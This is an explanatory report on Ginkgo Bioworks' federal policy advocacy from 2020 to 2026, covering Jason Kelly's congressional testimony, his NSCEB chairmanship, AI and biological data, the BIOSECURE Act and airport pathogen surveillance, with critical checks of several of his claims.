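# Ginkgo Bioworks' federal policy work on AI, biosecurity and biotechnology competition, 2020–2026

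## The company and its first requests to Congress, 2020–2021

Ginkgo Bioworks is a synthetic biology company in Boston that engineers living cells for other companies. From the COVID-19 pandemic until a sale in April 2026, it also had a business that detected and tracked disease. Since 2020, its chief executive, Jason Kelly, and the former head of the disease-tracking business, Matthew McKnight, have appeared before Congress and federal commissions to ask for public investment in biotechnology. They have described China as a rival, biological data as the raw material of AI for biology, and routine monitoring for pathogens as a defense against both natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks. Several of their requests would also have brought Ginkgo money or customers.

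### What Ginkgo does

Kelly, three of his PhD classmates and a professor left MIT in 2008 to start the company. Kelly described their aim as making biology easier to engineer (*Testimony of Jason Kelly*, 2021). Their field, synthetic biology, involves designing and changing the DNA of cells so that the cells make a product or perform a task. This depends on reading and writing DNA. DNA sequencing reads the order of the four chemical letters (A, C, G and T) along a stretch of DNA. DNA synthesis, which Kelly usually calls DNA printing, builds a new stretch with the sequence a designer specifies.

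Ginkgo sells this work as a service and does it in automated laboratories that it calls foundries. Its customers come from the chemical, pharmaceutical, food and energy industries, according to *Jason Kelly, Ph.D*, a biographical note from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a 2021 hearing.

One of Kelly's favorite projects shows how a foundry works. Corn needs a lot of nitrogen fertilizer, while soybeans need little because microbes on their roots pull nitrogen from the air and feed it to the plant. Ginkgo and Bayer's crop science arm set up a $100 million joint venture, Joyn Bio, to develop microbes that would do the same for corn. Scientists read the soybean microbe's genetic code, redesign it on a computer, print the new DNA, put it into a microbe that already lives on corn, and test the result. First designs often work poorly, so a foundry builds and measures many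 variants and uses the measurements to guide the next round. Kelly told the Senate Commerce Committee that the Boston site had 100,000 square feet of equipment with human operators, according to the official hearing transcript, *Securing U.S. Leadership in the Bioeconomy* (2020). Biological design tools can now do part of the design step. These are AI models trained on biological data to predict or propose proteins, DNA sequences or other biological designs.

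Ginkgo's second business grew out of its pandemic work. By Kelly's account, the company gave partners $25 million worth of access to its laboratories to develop vaccines, treatments and tests. It worked with Moderna and others on making the raw materials for nucleic acid vaccines. It also shifted much of its capacity to low-cost COVID-19 testing, which it ran in classrooms from rural Massachusetts to Baltimore and Milwaukee to help schools reopen and stay open. Kelly did not report the number of tests or the revenue from them. From testing, the company moved into biosurveillance, the routine collection and analysis of samples to detect pathogens early, and later ran this work under the name Ginkgo Biosecurity.

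### Testimony, comments and lobbying

A company can put its case to the federal government in several ways, which leave very different records. Witnesses testify at the invitation of a committee or commission. They submit a written statement, usually speak for about five minutes and then answer questions, all on the public record. Comments are written replies to an agency that has proposed a rule or asked for information. Anyone may send them, and agencies generally publish them.

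Lobbying is direct contact with officials, on behalf of an employer or client, to influence a law or policy. Federal law requires lobbyists to report how much they spend and which issues they raise, but not what they say to officials. Testimony does not count as lobbying under that law, even when a chief executive uses it to ask for money. It is the best evidence of Ginkgo's early positions because it records Kelly's own words and, in the Senate, his answers to questions.

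### The Senate hearing of March 2020

Kelly testified on March 3, 2020, before a Senate Commerce subcommittee chaired by Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican. The other witnesses were Jason Gammack of Inscripta, a Colorado maker of genome-engineering instruments; Megan Palmer, who studies biotechnology and security at Stanford; and Timothy Donohue, a bacteriologist who ran a federally funded bioenergy center in Wisconsin.

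Kelly spent most of his opening remarks explaining the field by comparing cells to computers. He said cells run on code that engineers can read and write, so they can be programmed. He put the cost of sequencing the first human genome at $100 million in 2000 and the price on a newly announced Chinese machine at $100, a millionfold drop in twenty years. He said the cost of writing DNA had fallen by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. The analogy is a good introduction to the subject, but it makes the technology sound somewhat more predictable than it is. Biologists often have to build a cell to find out what its code will do, which programmers can usually tell by reading theirs, and this is a large part of why Ginkgo needs a foundry.

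Kelly's main request, in his written statement *Testimony of Jason Kelly* (2020), was for "robust investments" in the federal research programs behind synthetic biology. He wrote that venture capitalists had invested more than $12 billion in the field's companies over ten years, but that private money tends to go to specific companies or projects. He did not think it was enough to keep the United States ahead. He also welcomed two bills then before Congress, the Industries of the Future Act of 2020 and the Engineering Biology Research and Development Act of 2019, the second of which the House had already passed.

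Under questioning he proposed something more concrete, a "U.S. genome survey" modeled on the U.S. Geological Survey, which would read the DNA of the country's plants, animals and microbes and make it available to American companies. He said, without giving a source, that the fifty states hold 30 percent of the world's biodiversity, and he compared this stock of genetic code to oil wells. He also wanted a much larger Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program, which gives federal research money to small firms. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that the program could grow by "a factor of a hundred" and still pay off. He almost certainly did not mean the number literally, because SBIR already paid out more than $2 billion a year, and a hundredfold increase would have exceeded all federal spending on research and development.

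The reasoning behind the SBIR request is better than the number. Kelly argued that venture investors cannot judge whether an unproven biological technology works, because that takes specialists in genetics or materials science. Agencies already employ such specialists to review grants, so a grant both pays for early work and shows investors that somebody competent has looked at the science. Kelly used Ginkgo as his example. Its first $5 million to $10 million came from federal sources, including the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation, and it had since raised $800 million privately. This is evidence that the mechanism can work, but it is weak evidence of how often it works, since companies that took the same grants and failed did not testify.

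On risk, Kelly's written statement was brief. Kelly wrote that Ginkgo recognized the "threats and opportunities" that synthetic biology posed to national security, and then described three government programs in which the company took part:

- a DARPA program to build better models for predicting the effects of genetic engineering
- a program called FELIX, from DARPA's counterpart in the intelligence agencies, IARPA, to work out whether someone has engineered a given DNA sequence
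- another IARPA program, Fun GCAT, to identify threatening DNA sequences faster

All three relate to real problems. But the statement does not describe how anyone might misuse the technology or propose rules to prevent it. It presents risk as a field in which Ginkgo was already doing government work.

In person, Kelly warned most strongly about losing to China. When Gardner asked how to keep the technology from violating human rights, citing China's use of DNA against the Uyghurs, Kelly answered mainly about market position. He said the United States should not end up in the same position in "programming life" as it had in 5G with Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker. BGI, a Chinese genomics company, had just announced that it could read DNA more cheaply than Illumina, the leading American firm, and Kelly concluded that the two countries were in a race.

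Palmer spoke next and warned that closing off data could deprive the country of the basic science on which these industries depend. She had said earlier that other governments might misread American work and reconsider using biology as a weapon, a risk Kelly did not mention.

### The China commission, April 2021

Thirteen months later Kelly testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to study the security side of the economic relationship with China and to recommend legislation. His three-page statement answered five questions from the commission, which partly explains why China was so prominent in it. But his view of the United States' position had also changed. In 2020 he had written that American companies like Ginkgo led the field, thanks to early public money. Now he wrote that the country was at a disadvantage because it had neglected synthetic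 biology for decades, and he did not reconcile this with his earlier claim.

He gave his evidence on Chinese investment in a single paragraph. He said that China had outspent the United States two to one on synthetic biology research in 2020, that a Chinese state investment fund had made a "huge investment" in BGI earlier in 2021, and that China was recruiting foreign scientists through schemes such as the Thousand Talents Plan.

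Kelly also wrote in his testimony that BGI and the Chinese Communist Party had widened China's access to genetic information by donating equipment abroad, as "a kind of extension of diplomacy". He cited a Reuters investigation of BGI's expansion during the pandemic but did not explain how the donations would give China this access. A donated machine gives BGI data only if the laboratory that receives it sends back results or samples, or if the machine itself transmits data.

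Kelly called non-human DNA data "the raw material of the bioeconomy", the part of the economy that makes goods and services with biology. Plants, animals, fungi and bacteria carry instructions for making a vast number of molecules, and companies had sold products based on natural sequences for decades. He expected many more such products as sequencing got cheaper and DNA programming improved. He argued that a country that controlled a large collection of this data could keep others from using it.

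As a remedy, Kelly wanted a multilateral system that gave countries fair access to sequences and a fair share of the benefits. He also wanted the United States to lead in writing the standards for hosting and sharing sequences, as it had done for personal computers and the internet. This is slightly at odds with the genome survey of 2020, which he had presented as a national asset and a source of soft power. The United States could build a large sequence library and also write the terms on which everyone shares, but Kelly did not say how much of the library he would open to Chinese firms.

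He closed with his requests to Congress:

- a massive increase in research and development funding
- support for training more people in the field, and, as he wrote elsewhere in the statement, for keeping them in the country afterwards
- a federal purchasing preference for biologically made products wherever they are available
- someone in the federal government with responsibility for a national biotechnology strategy, on the model of cybersecurity

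He called the last of these the most important. Elsewhere he asked for better support for companies that supply core technologies such as DNA synthesis.

### Did China spend twice as much?

The two-to-one claim is the only figure Kelly gave for the gap between the countries, and neither of its two footnotes supports it.

The first leads to a March 2021 CNBC report, based on China's national statistics, that China spent 2.44 trillion yuan ($378 billion) on research and development in 2020. China's State Council (2021) later published almost the same sum. The total covers every field, so it doesn't show how much China spent on synthetic biology.

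The second footnote cites the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2020), which puts the federal research budget at $156.0 billion for fiscal year 2020. The report lists biotechnology among the administration's priority industries but gives no total for biotechnology or synthetic biology and no comparison with China.

Kelly did not show his arithmetic, but "twice as much" may come from dividing $378 billion by $156.0 billion, which gives about 2.4. If it does, the comparison is invalid even for research in general, because the Chinese figure includes spending by companies and the American one does not. That omission is large, since business funded 85 percent of American development work and 54 percent of applied research in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service.

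Counting all funders in both countries reverses the result. American research spending was about 3 percent of GDP, according to the South China Morning Post's *China sees slower R&D growth in 2020* (2021), compared with 2.4 percent in China. American GDP was roughly $21 trillion, so the United States spent about $630 billion, around two-thirds more than China at market exchange rates.

The commission received a precise, footnoted ratio for spending on synthetic biology, but the sources behind it contain no figure for that field in either country. China may still have spent more. Kelly thought so, and Gammack had told the senators in 2020 that China was outspending the United States.

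### What Ginkgo stood to gain

The purchasing preference would have helped Ginkgo most directly. Kelly wrote that it would "expand the market of our products". More research money would have gone through agencies that had funded the company before. The genome survey would have given Ginkgo free raw material. Kelly described the company as the world's largest user of DNA printing, so it had the means to use that material, and public support for DNA synthesis firms would have helped its suppliers.

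Ginkgo would have benefited less directly from a bigger SBIR program. The program is open only to firms with up to 500 employees, and Ginkgo had passed that size by April 2021. But a bigger program would have produced more small biotechnology companies, which are potential customers for a foundry.

The request for a national strategy is the hardest to attribute to self-interest, because Palmer, who did not speak for a company, had asked the Senate for something similar in 2020. She wanted a coordinating office with its own staff to bring together the agencies that deal with science, security and the economy. She and Gammack also supported more money for the National Science Foundation. This agreement shows that the requests were common in the field, but not that they were right, since universities also depend on federal grants. Kelly was also open about what public money had already done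 for Ginkgo.

AI hardly appears in either testimony. In 2020 Kelly mentioned it in passing, as "computers that think", while explaining why the public found synthetic biology harder to picture. Later in the hearing he called federal AI policy a "good roadmap" for coordinating a technology that involves many agencies. The DARPA program on predicting the effects of genetic engineering was close to what people now call a biological design tool, but he did not describe it as AI. He did not mention AI in his 2021 statement, even where he called DNA sequences a raw material. Donohue, the bacteriologist at the Senate hearing, did mention it, predicting in one sentence of his written statement that AI would become increasingly important as the bioeconomy developed.

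## Competition with China and biological data for AI, 2022–2025

In his early testimony, Kelly asked for research money and DNA sequences and hardly mentioned AI. By March 2024 he was leading a federal commission on biotechnology and security, and telling Congress that AI had made biological data a matter of national security and that Ginkgo's laboratories could produce such data.

### Kelly as commission chair

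Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022. It told the commission to review how biotechnology would affect the Defense Department's work and to recommend action to Congress and the federal government. The senior Republican and Democrat on the House and Senate armed services committees each chose two commissioners, one sitting legislator and one person from outside Congress. The party leaders in each chamber chose the other four, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Armed Services Committees Leadership Announces Chair and Vice Chair Selections*. The twelve included Senator Todd Young of Indiana, Representative Ro Khanna of California and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Kelly became chair, and Michelle Rozo, who had worked on biotechnology policy at the White House, became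 vice chair.

Inside Defense reported that the committees named Kelly chair nine months after they announced the first eight members in March 2022, which dates his appointment to December 2022. Young replaced him 21 months later, on September 12, 2024. In the NSCEB's announcement, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Selects Senator Todd Young as Chair* (2024), the leaders of the armed services committees thanked Kelly for his service over "the past eighteen months", which would put his start in March 2023. They did not explain the figure, but they may have counted from the beginning of the commission's work.

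The only reason Kelly gave for leaving was to return to "focusing all of my attention on Ginkgo". This is plausible, since the company was cutting 35 percent of its workforce that year, according to Scrip's trade-press page *Ginkgo Bioworks*. Neither Kelly nor the committee leaders mentioned a conflict of interest or any Ginkgo business with Chinese firms.

Kelly had a potential conflict of interest because he was advising Congress on an industry in which his own company could receive federal money. Congress had accepted some of this risk by putting industry experts on the commission. Kelly handled it by stating which role he was speaking in, though he made much the same arguments in both.

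### The House testimony of March 2024

On February 12, 2024, members of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) toured Ginkgo's site in Boston (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2024). Kelly testified before the committee in Washington on March 7. He opened both his written and spoken testimony by saying that he was representing Ginkgo and not speaking as NSCEB chair. The other witnesses were Tara O'Toole of In-Q-Tel, which invests in start-ups whose technology could help American security agencies, and Charles Clancy of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government.

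Kelly (2024), in *Written Testimony of Jason Kelly*, began by explaining that a biotechnology company used to need its own building, equipment and team of scientists doing experiments by hand. Software companies had faced a similar burden until cloud providers such as Amazon let them rent computing power. In semiconductors, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes chips for companies such as Nvidia that design them but own no factories. Kelly presented Ginkgo's foundry as the equivalent for biology. The company had spent more than $1 billion on its platform, which combined over 300,000 square feet of automated laboratories with Codebase, its store of reusable biological data. Kelly wrote that the cost of each project would fall as Ginkgo took on more of them.

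Kelly then turned to AI and explained how a language model learns, in spoken remarks recorded in the hearing transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Growing Stakes* (2024). Programmers remove a word from a sentence and have the model predict it. If the prediction is wrong, they adjust the model's numerical weights, and they repeat this over billions of sentences. The method is not specific to English, so it also works on genes, which are strings of letters with a beginning and an end, often about 1,000 letters long. Kelly expected AI to become superhuman at writing DNA long before it became superhuman at law, because people invented law and are good at it, while nobody can read or write DNA fluently.

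The obstacle was a lack of suitable data. OpenAI could train its models on an enormous amount of written English, but "there is no Library of Congress of biological data", Kelly wrote. Sequences are plentiful in nature, but they are unlabeled. Kelly made this point more clearly in ChinaTalk's *Biotech 201*, an interview that he and Rozo gave as chair and vice chair of the NSCEB. Image models learned from pictures with labels such as "dog" or "balloon", and a model for biology similarly needs genes labeled with what each one does.

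Those records have to come from experiments, and Kelly called the foundry a "data factory" for producing them. Its robots could test large numbers of genes and designs, and the results could be used to train a model. He wrote that Ginkgo would start expanding into a new 250,000-square-foot building, Biofab1, in early 2025, raising its capacity to generate data at least tenfold. The building would have less than doubled Ginkgo's laboratory space, so most of the increase had to come from faster or denser automation, which he did not describe. He also cited a partnership with Google Cloud, announced in summer 2023, to develop large language models for biology using Ginkgo's laboratories and data.

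Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked whether most of the world would go to a Chinese firm if it had the best data, much as people default to Google for searches. Kelly said that was "very much correct". He told another member that the United States could not define the rules without the largest data asset. He expected a "ChatGPT moment" for DNA models within two years and thought the country had to get there first. His written statement concluded that leadership in the bioeconomy would "flow from the Foundry", which could become a national asset, as SpaceX was for space and TSMC for electronics.

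### What Kelly said about China

Kelly warned that many countries, including American partners, relied on BGI and other Chinese companies to detect pathogens, a business in which Ginkgo competed. He repeated his 2021 complaint that BGI was giving equipment away. Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the committee, suggested that Ginkgo had better technology, and Kelly replied, "I certainly think so". But Clancy told the committee that BGI and WuXi, a Chinese group that does contract research and manufacturing for drug companies, succeeded because they "offer a superior product in many cases".

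Kelly's most useful figures were for biologics, drugs that living cells produce. He said the American share of world production had fallen from 35 percent in 2018 to 30 percent in 2022, while China's had risen from 7 to 15 percent. He acknowledged that the later American figure was for North America, and he gave no source. But if the Chinese numbers are right, they are better evidence of China's progress than the spending ratio he gave in 2021, because they measure the industry in question.

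He was also less hostile to China than his audience. He said he would have "no problem" with a Chinese manufacturer building a plant in the United States, and he suggested that the two governments could cooperate to keep biological weapons from terrorists and others. Several members worried about China collecting Americans' DNA, but Kelly said he was more concerned about non-human sequences, such as those of viruses. He also preferred non-human data for training AI, because human genomes raise "enormous privacy issues" and humans are only one of many species.

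His requests mostly followed from the argument about data. He wanted investment in laboratory automation and noted that public versions of Ginkgo's foundries existed. He suggested that the government get drug companies to pool their safety data on failed drugs, so that AI models could learn to predict a drug's safety before a clinical trial. He also proposed a "national parks genome project", which was similar to, but smaller than, the genome survey he had suggested in 2020.

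One request, which had little to do with AI, concerned the regulation of agricultural biotechnology. Kelly said that rules from the 1980s treated a genetic change to a plant about as strictly as a new drug, although the plant would earn far less. As a result, he said, fewer than 5 percent of biotechnology start-ups worked in agriculture. Ginkgo had a direct interest in the issue because it was still working with Bayer on microbes that supply crops with nitrogen. Kelly complained that every engineered microbe sent across a state line needed its own regulatory process.

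### Testing the chip comparison

The comparison holds for the cost of equipment. Laboratory robots are expensive, and a small company does not have enough work to keep them running, so it makes sense for many companies to share them.

The comparison with TSMC is much weaker on what the customer buys. TSMC receives a finished design and makes huge numbers of copies, which the customer sells. Ginkgo's customers usually arrive with a problem and pay for research that may fail. Projects also differ, so it is harder to spread the cost of one over the next. Kelly partly conceded this to ChinaTalk when he said that people did not design cells and have to measure them extensively to learn how they work. Clancy told the committee that synthetic biology was "still artisanal in nature".

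Clancy also proposed a different remedy, standard data formats and interfaces that would let many laboratories work together. He compared this to American telecommunications policy, which tries to break the cell tower into interchangeable parts from different suppliers. If he is right, the United States needs common standards more than it needs one very large foundry.

Kelly's example also counts against his claim that leadership comes from the foundry. He told the committee in writing that Nvidia became the largest chip company without making its own chips. The United States leads in chip design while depending on Taiwan for production. That dependence is a good reason to want biological foundries at home, in case war or a blockade cuts off supply, but it does not show that whoever owns the laboratories will lead the industry.

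### Public data and private data

The strongest evidence for Kelly's view of AI was AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shape of a protein from its sequence. Kelly told ChinaTalk that in 2020 it "basically ended the competition" that scientists regularly hold to test such predictions. Google trained AlphaFold on data from the Protein Data Bank, a shared public database of protein structures, rather than on data from a commercial foundry.

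Kelly drew the same lesson, saying that no venture capitalist would pay for a dataset like this because the benefit goes to the whole field, and that the government should therefore lead in creating more of them. This is a good argument for public data, but not for Ginkgo's Codebase, which is private. O'Toole told the committee that companies and health systems keep their data separate mostly because they hope to profit from it, and only partly because of privacy. Kelly's argument would be compatible with Ginkgo's business if the government paid foundries to generate data and then published it, which would also give Ginkgo a large customer. Kelly did not say on what terms Ginkgo would share its data.

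He also did not name a leading AI model that had learned from Ginkgo's data. The models he expected from the Google Cloud partnership were still in development. In Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo Technology Network Launches*, which announced a scheme to offer customers tools from more than 25 partners, the company's head of AI said there were "no silver bullets yet in biological design". That describes the field fairly, but a company with a decisive lead in data would have had less reason to bring in other companies' models.

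Kelly's two-year forecast ran out in March 2026, and it is hard to judge whether it came true. He had told ChinaTalk that he did not know how anyone would recognize a ChatGPT moment in biology. Rozo proposed a better test, which was whether the share of drugs that succeed in clinical trials rises from below 10 percent to 70 or 80 percent. She added that the breakthrough might happen inside a private company, where the public would not see it. These problems also make it hard to check the claim that China might get there first.

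Who is ahead on data is also unclear. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, called China's national gene bank the largest genomic database in the world, and O'Toole agreed that China was collecting faster. But van der Kley writes in *PRC Fears Dependence on US-led Core Biotech Tools* that Europe, the United States and Japan largely maintain the data infrastructure on which biological research relies worldwide. China responded to its dependence on that infrastructure by building its own databases, and it restricts access to them. Kelly's line about the Library of Congress is therefore too strong for raw sequences, which large databases already hold, but closer to the truth for data on what the sequences do.

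Claire Laporte of Ginkgo testified to the House on patents for AI-assisted inventions. The issue is important to Ginkgo because American law requires a human inventor, and the company's customers will want to own inventions designed with the help of its models.

### Ginkgo's finances after the hearing

Kelly told the committee in March 2024 that Ginkgo had more than 1,200 employees and would keep investing in its platform. On that headcount, the 35 percent cut later that year meant losing roughly 400 jobs. By November, Ginkgo had told investors that it expected the cuts to save over $85 million a year by mid-2025 and that it was consolidating its sites. It hoped to break even by the end of 2026 on adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit that excludes interest, taxes and several other costs.

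Within a year of promising a large expansion, Ginkgo was shrinking. This casts doubt on Kelly's argument that scale would make each project cheaper and that customers would come from across the economy, though it does not show that the laboratories were technically poor or that the country has no use for them. TSMC is valuable to the United States partly because its customers pay enough to keep it at the front of its industry. A foundry that loses money might still deserve public support, as many research facilities do, but Kelly would then have to argue for a subsidy, and he presented Ginkgo to the committee as a company that would succeed commercially.

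### The BIOSECURE Act

While Kelly chaired the NSCEB, Congress was considering the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal dealings with certain foreign biotechnology companies. The original bill named BGI, the related companies MGI and Complete Genomics, and WuXi AppTec, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

In a January 31, 2024 letter, the NSCEB (2024) supported a ban on federal purchases from such firms. The commissioners wrote that Chinese law required BGI to share data with the government and that BGI had received state support, including a $1.5 billion loan. They warned that BGI could drive competitors out of the market, as Huawei had in telecommunications. They also warned that a ban alone could make research harder or more expensive for Americans, and asked Congress to consider supporting domestic companies that offer the same products and services. In May, Rozo, Young and colleagues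 (2024) endorsed the BIOSECURE Act.

Kelly signed neither letter. The NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Expresses Support for the BIOSECURE ACT* (2024) attributed the May endorsement to "several Commissioners". Kelly chaired the commission and his company competed with BGI, which was a good reason not to sign, but nobody gave that reason publicly. Three other commissioners, including Khanna, also signed neither letter.

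Kelly did not take a position on the bill at the March hearing either. Gallagher asked all three witnesses whether taxpayers' money should go to Chinese biotechnology companies that commit human rights violations and work with the Chinese military. O'Toole and Clancy said no. Kelly answered, "Commit human rights violations, no", and did not mention the military, though he may just have been answering a compound question quickly. He was firmer in his written statement, which called it unwise to rely on China for "fundamental R&D services or essential biosecurity tools", both of which Ginkgo sold.

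A revised version of the BIOSECURE Act became law as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. It dropped the list of named companies and changed how the government identifies companies of concern. It covers genetic sequencers and other laboratory equipment, as well as services for biological research, development, production, analysis and detection, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act of 2026*. Ginkgo stood to gain if Chinese competitors lost work, whatever Kelly thought of the bill. ABC News' *Congress targets Chinese influence in health tech. It could come with tradeoffs* reported in September 2024 that some analysts saw the effort as more about competition between industries than about protecting personal data.

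### The commission's final report

The NSCEB published its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, in April 2025, seven months after Kelly left. The report's first recommendation was a National Biotechnology Coordination Office. This was close to what Kelly had called his most important request in 2021, that someone in government be responsible for a national strategy. He had returned to the theme at the 2024 hearing, saying that several agencies often reviewed the same thing and were "a bit prickly" when the commission raised it. The commission also took up two of his other causes, training more people for the field and modernizing regulation.

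Kelly shares the credit for this with Palmer, who had asked the Senate for a coordinating office in 2020, and O'Toole, who also told the House that such an office would have great value. But Kelly led the commission when it delivered its interim report in December 2023, so he had a better chance than most witnesses to shape what followed.

By August 1, 2026, Congress had enacted 26 provisions that reflected 25 of the commission's recommendations "either in full or in part", according to the NSCEB (2026). The commission's count does not distinguish complete programs from partial steps or show how much funding either received. In September 2026, several workforce proposals were still bills, as was a plan to put a senior Commerce Department official in charge of biomanufacturing competitiveness. The commission's mandate ends on December 31, 2026.

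### Kelly's later statements on China

On June 9, 2025, Kelly appeared at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, with Gallagher, who had by then left Congress. Hudson wrote in its announcement, *Why the US Needs to Win the Biotechnology Race against the CCP*, that there was strong evidence that China was working on "genetically selective bioweapons", and called Kelly a leading expert on such programs. At the 2024 hearing, Gallagher, not Kelly, had brought up genetically tailored weapons, and Kelly had offered no evidence about Chinese military research.

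By November 2026, Kelly was using stronger language. He endorsed a new report by the House Select Committee on the CCP on reducing American dependence on China for medicines, which called for measures to stop clinical trials from moving there. In the committee's *Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee’s Biotech Policy Recommendations* (2026), he said the United States was "rapidly offshoring" biotechnology to China and Congress had to act quickly to protect the country's "frontier bio labs".

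## Biosurveillance and AI-enabled threats, 2024–2025

Kelly's March 2024 testimony to the House also covered defense against disease, which Ginkgo sold alongside its laboratory services. He called the failure to find the source of COVID-19 "the largest intelligence failure since 9/11", according to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the CCP. In Florida, where he grew up, forecasters track hurricanes from the coast of Africa, but he said American health officials usually learn of a new disease when many people are already sick in hospitals. He wanted the biological equivalent of radar stations, some of which Ginkgo was already running.

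A virus on a plane arriving at a US airport is already in the country. Sampling there can still detect it before hospitals do, but tracking it before it reaches the US requires stations abroad. Kelly mentioned Ginkgo's work in Rwanda and at Delhi's airport for that reason.

### How a bioradar works

Ginkgo calls its sampling and sequencing sites bioradars. Its researchers and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tried out the aircraft version at New York's John F. Kennedy airport in August and September 2022, on flights from Britain, France and the Netherlands. Morfino, Bart and colleagues (2023), in *Aircraft Wastewater Surveillance for Early Detection of SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, describe the steps:

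1. During normal maintenance, a worker fits a collection device between the plane's lavatory port and the service truck's hose and draws off about a liter of sewage. This adds roughly three minutes.
2. A laboratory uses magnetic nanoparticles to concentrate any virus in the sample.
3. A PCR test, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect, looks for the coronavirus.
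4. If the test is positive, the laboratory sequences the virus. Software separates the strains that different passengers have left in the mixture and matches each one to a known variant.
5. Results that pass a quality check go to the airline, to public databases and to CDC's national wastewater system.

The laboratory tested 80 samples and found the virus in 65, but only 25 gave a sequence good enough to identify a variant. Those variants closely matched the ones circulating in Western Europe, which suggests that the method works, though it gave no early warning here. The method also depends on passengers using the lavatory. At Kigali's airport in Rwanda, wastewater samples from flights of more than six hours had nearly five times the odds of testing positive, according to *Early detection of SARS-CoV-2 variants using genomic surveillance*. Morfino and colleagues add that residue from an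 earlier flight can contaminate a sample, and that connecting passengers make it hard to tell where a variant came from.

Nasal swabs can trace a variant to an individual traveler. On August 10, 2023, ten people arriving at Dulles airport near Washington volunteered swabs, which a laboratory tested as a single pool. On August 17 it found a new variant, BA.2.86. Each traveler had given a second swab, so the laboratory could test them individually, and by August 20 it had traced the variant to a US resident returning from Japan, according to *Early Identification of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2.86 Variant*. American officials then notified the Japanese authorities.

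Both methods belong to CDC's Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance program, which CDC began in September 2021 with Ginkgo and XpresCheck, a company that ran airport testing stations. The program started by swabbing travelers at Kennedy, Newark and San Francisco airports, added Atlanta when the Omicron variant emerged that November, and had reached seven airports by early 2023. More than 110,000 travelers took part between November 2021 and February 2023, according to CDC's *Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance for Early Detection of New SARS-CoV-2 Variants*. By October 2023, CDC was enrolling about 300,000 travelers a year, and it described the program as the country's second-largest source of coronavirus sequences.

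### The 42-day warning

Kelly told the committee in writing that Ginkgo had sequenced "biothreats from aircraft wastewater at six U.S. airports" and identified a COVID-19 variant 42 days before it appeared in American clinics. He cited no source. The 42-day figure almost certainly comes from the airport program's first months, which Wegrzyn, Appiah, Morfino and colleagues described in a study covering four airports from September 2021 to January 2022.

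In that period the program detected two Omicron subvariants early. According to TIME, it found BA.3 in a sample from December 3, 2021, 43 days before any other testing site in North America, and BA.2 in a sample from December 14, seven days ahead of other reports. CDC rounds these leads to six weeks (42 days) and one week, so the variant in Kelly's written statement must be BA.3.

The early detection was real, but Kelly got most of the details wrong. The samples were nasal swabs, not wastewater, which CDC did not start collecting from aircraft until August 2022, eight months later. At the time of the detection, the program was at four airports, not six. Six airports collected swabs in October 2023, when only Kennedy, San Francisco and Boston collected wastewater. In his spoken testimony, Kelly also attributed the long lead time to the wrong variant, saying that Ginkgo caught BA.2 "40 days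 before it showed up in hospitals".

The mix-up over variants matters because BA.2 caused most American infections in the spring of 2022, while BA.3 stayed rare. Airport testing gave a week's notice of BA.2. Its lead on BA.3 was probably longer because clinics sequence only some of their patients' samples and can take a long time to find a rare variant. They would detect a fast-spreading virus sooner, which would shrink the airports' lead.

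The program does not always detect a variant before clinical testing does. The first American case of BA.2.86 came from a patient tested at a health care facility on August 3, 2023, a week before the Dulles swab. Officials reported the case on August 17, the same day the program identified the variant in the Dulles pool, according to *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.2.86*.

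The 42 days are even weaker evidence about detecting a new or engineered pathogen. The laboratory used a PCR test for the coronavirus and sequenced only the positives, so it would have missed an unfamiliar virus in the same swab. Ginkgo later widened the search, and Ginkgo Biosecurity's product page, *Ginkgo Canopy*, advertises tracking of more than 30 pathogens at airports, but those pathogens are still chosen in advance. Detecting an unlisted pathogen takes metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample without choosing a target first. It costs more, and in sewage most of the material it reads comes from harmless bacteria.

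Research from outside the company supports the narrower claim that airport sewage can reveal coronavirus variants. Researchers in Berlin analyzed 26 wastewater samples and found mutations missing from some of the clinical data of the time, which covered more than 50,000 patient samples. Their paper, *Swift Realisation of Wastewater-Based SARS-CoV-2 Surveillance for Aircraft and Airports*, reports that airports in France, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and Australia detected Omicron before clinics did or at the same time. The evidence from aircraft and airports "remains limited" for other viruses and for bacteria, according to a 2026 review, *Aircraft and Airport Wastewater Surveillance for Public Health Preparedness*.

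### 150 samples and 48 hours

Kelly wrote that Ginkgo averaged more than 150 samples a week from airplanes and municipal wastewater and analyzed them "within 48 hours from data receipt". The 48 hours begin when the sequencing data arrive, after someone has collected, shipped, tested and sequenced the sample. Sequencing alone usually takes five to seven days, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023), and at Dulles a week passed between the swab and the result.

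Kelly could have made a good case with the slower, complete figure of a week, which is still fast for the field. *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2* reports that when BA.3.2, a later variant, spread around the world, the first countries to find it in patients took a median of 18 days to get from sample to published sequence.

He also wrote that programs in Ukraine, Qatar and Rwanda gave insight into more than 105 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The Kigali study suggests how a few sites can produce such a number. Its wastewater came from flights out of eight countries, but the researchers estimated from past bookings that the passengers came from 103 countries. A country counts toward that total even if only one passenger came from it, which is far too few to show what is spreading there.

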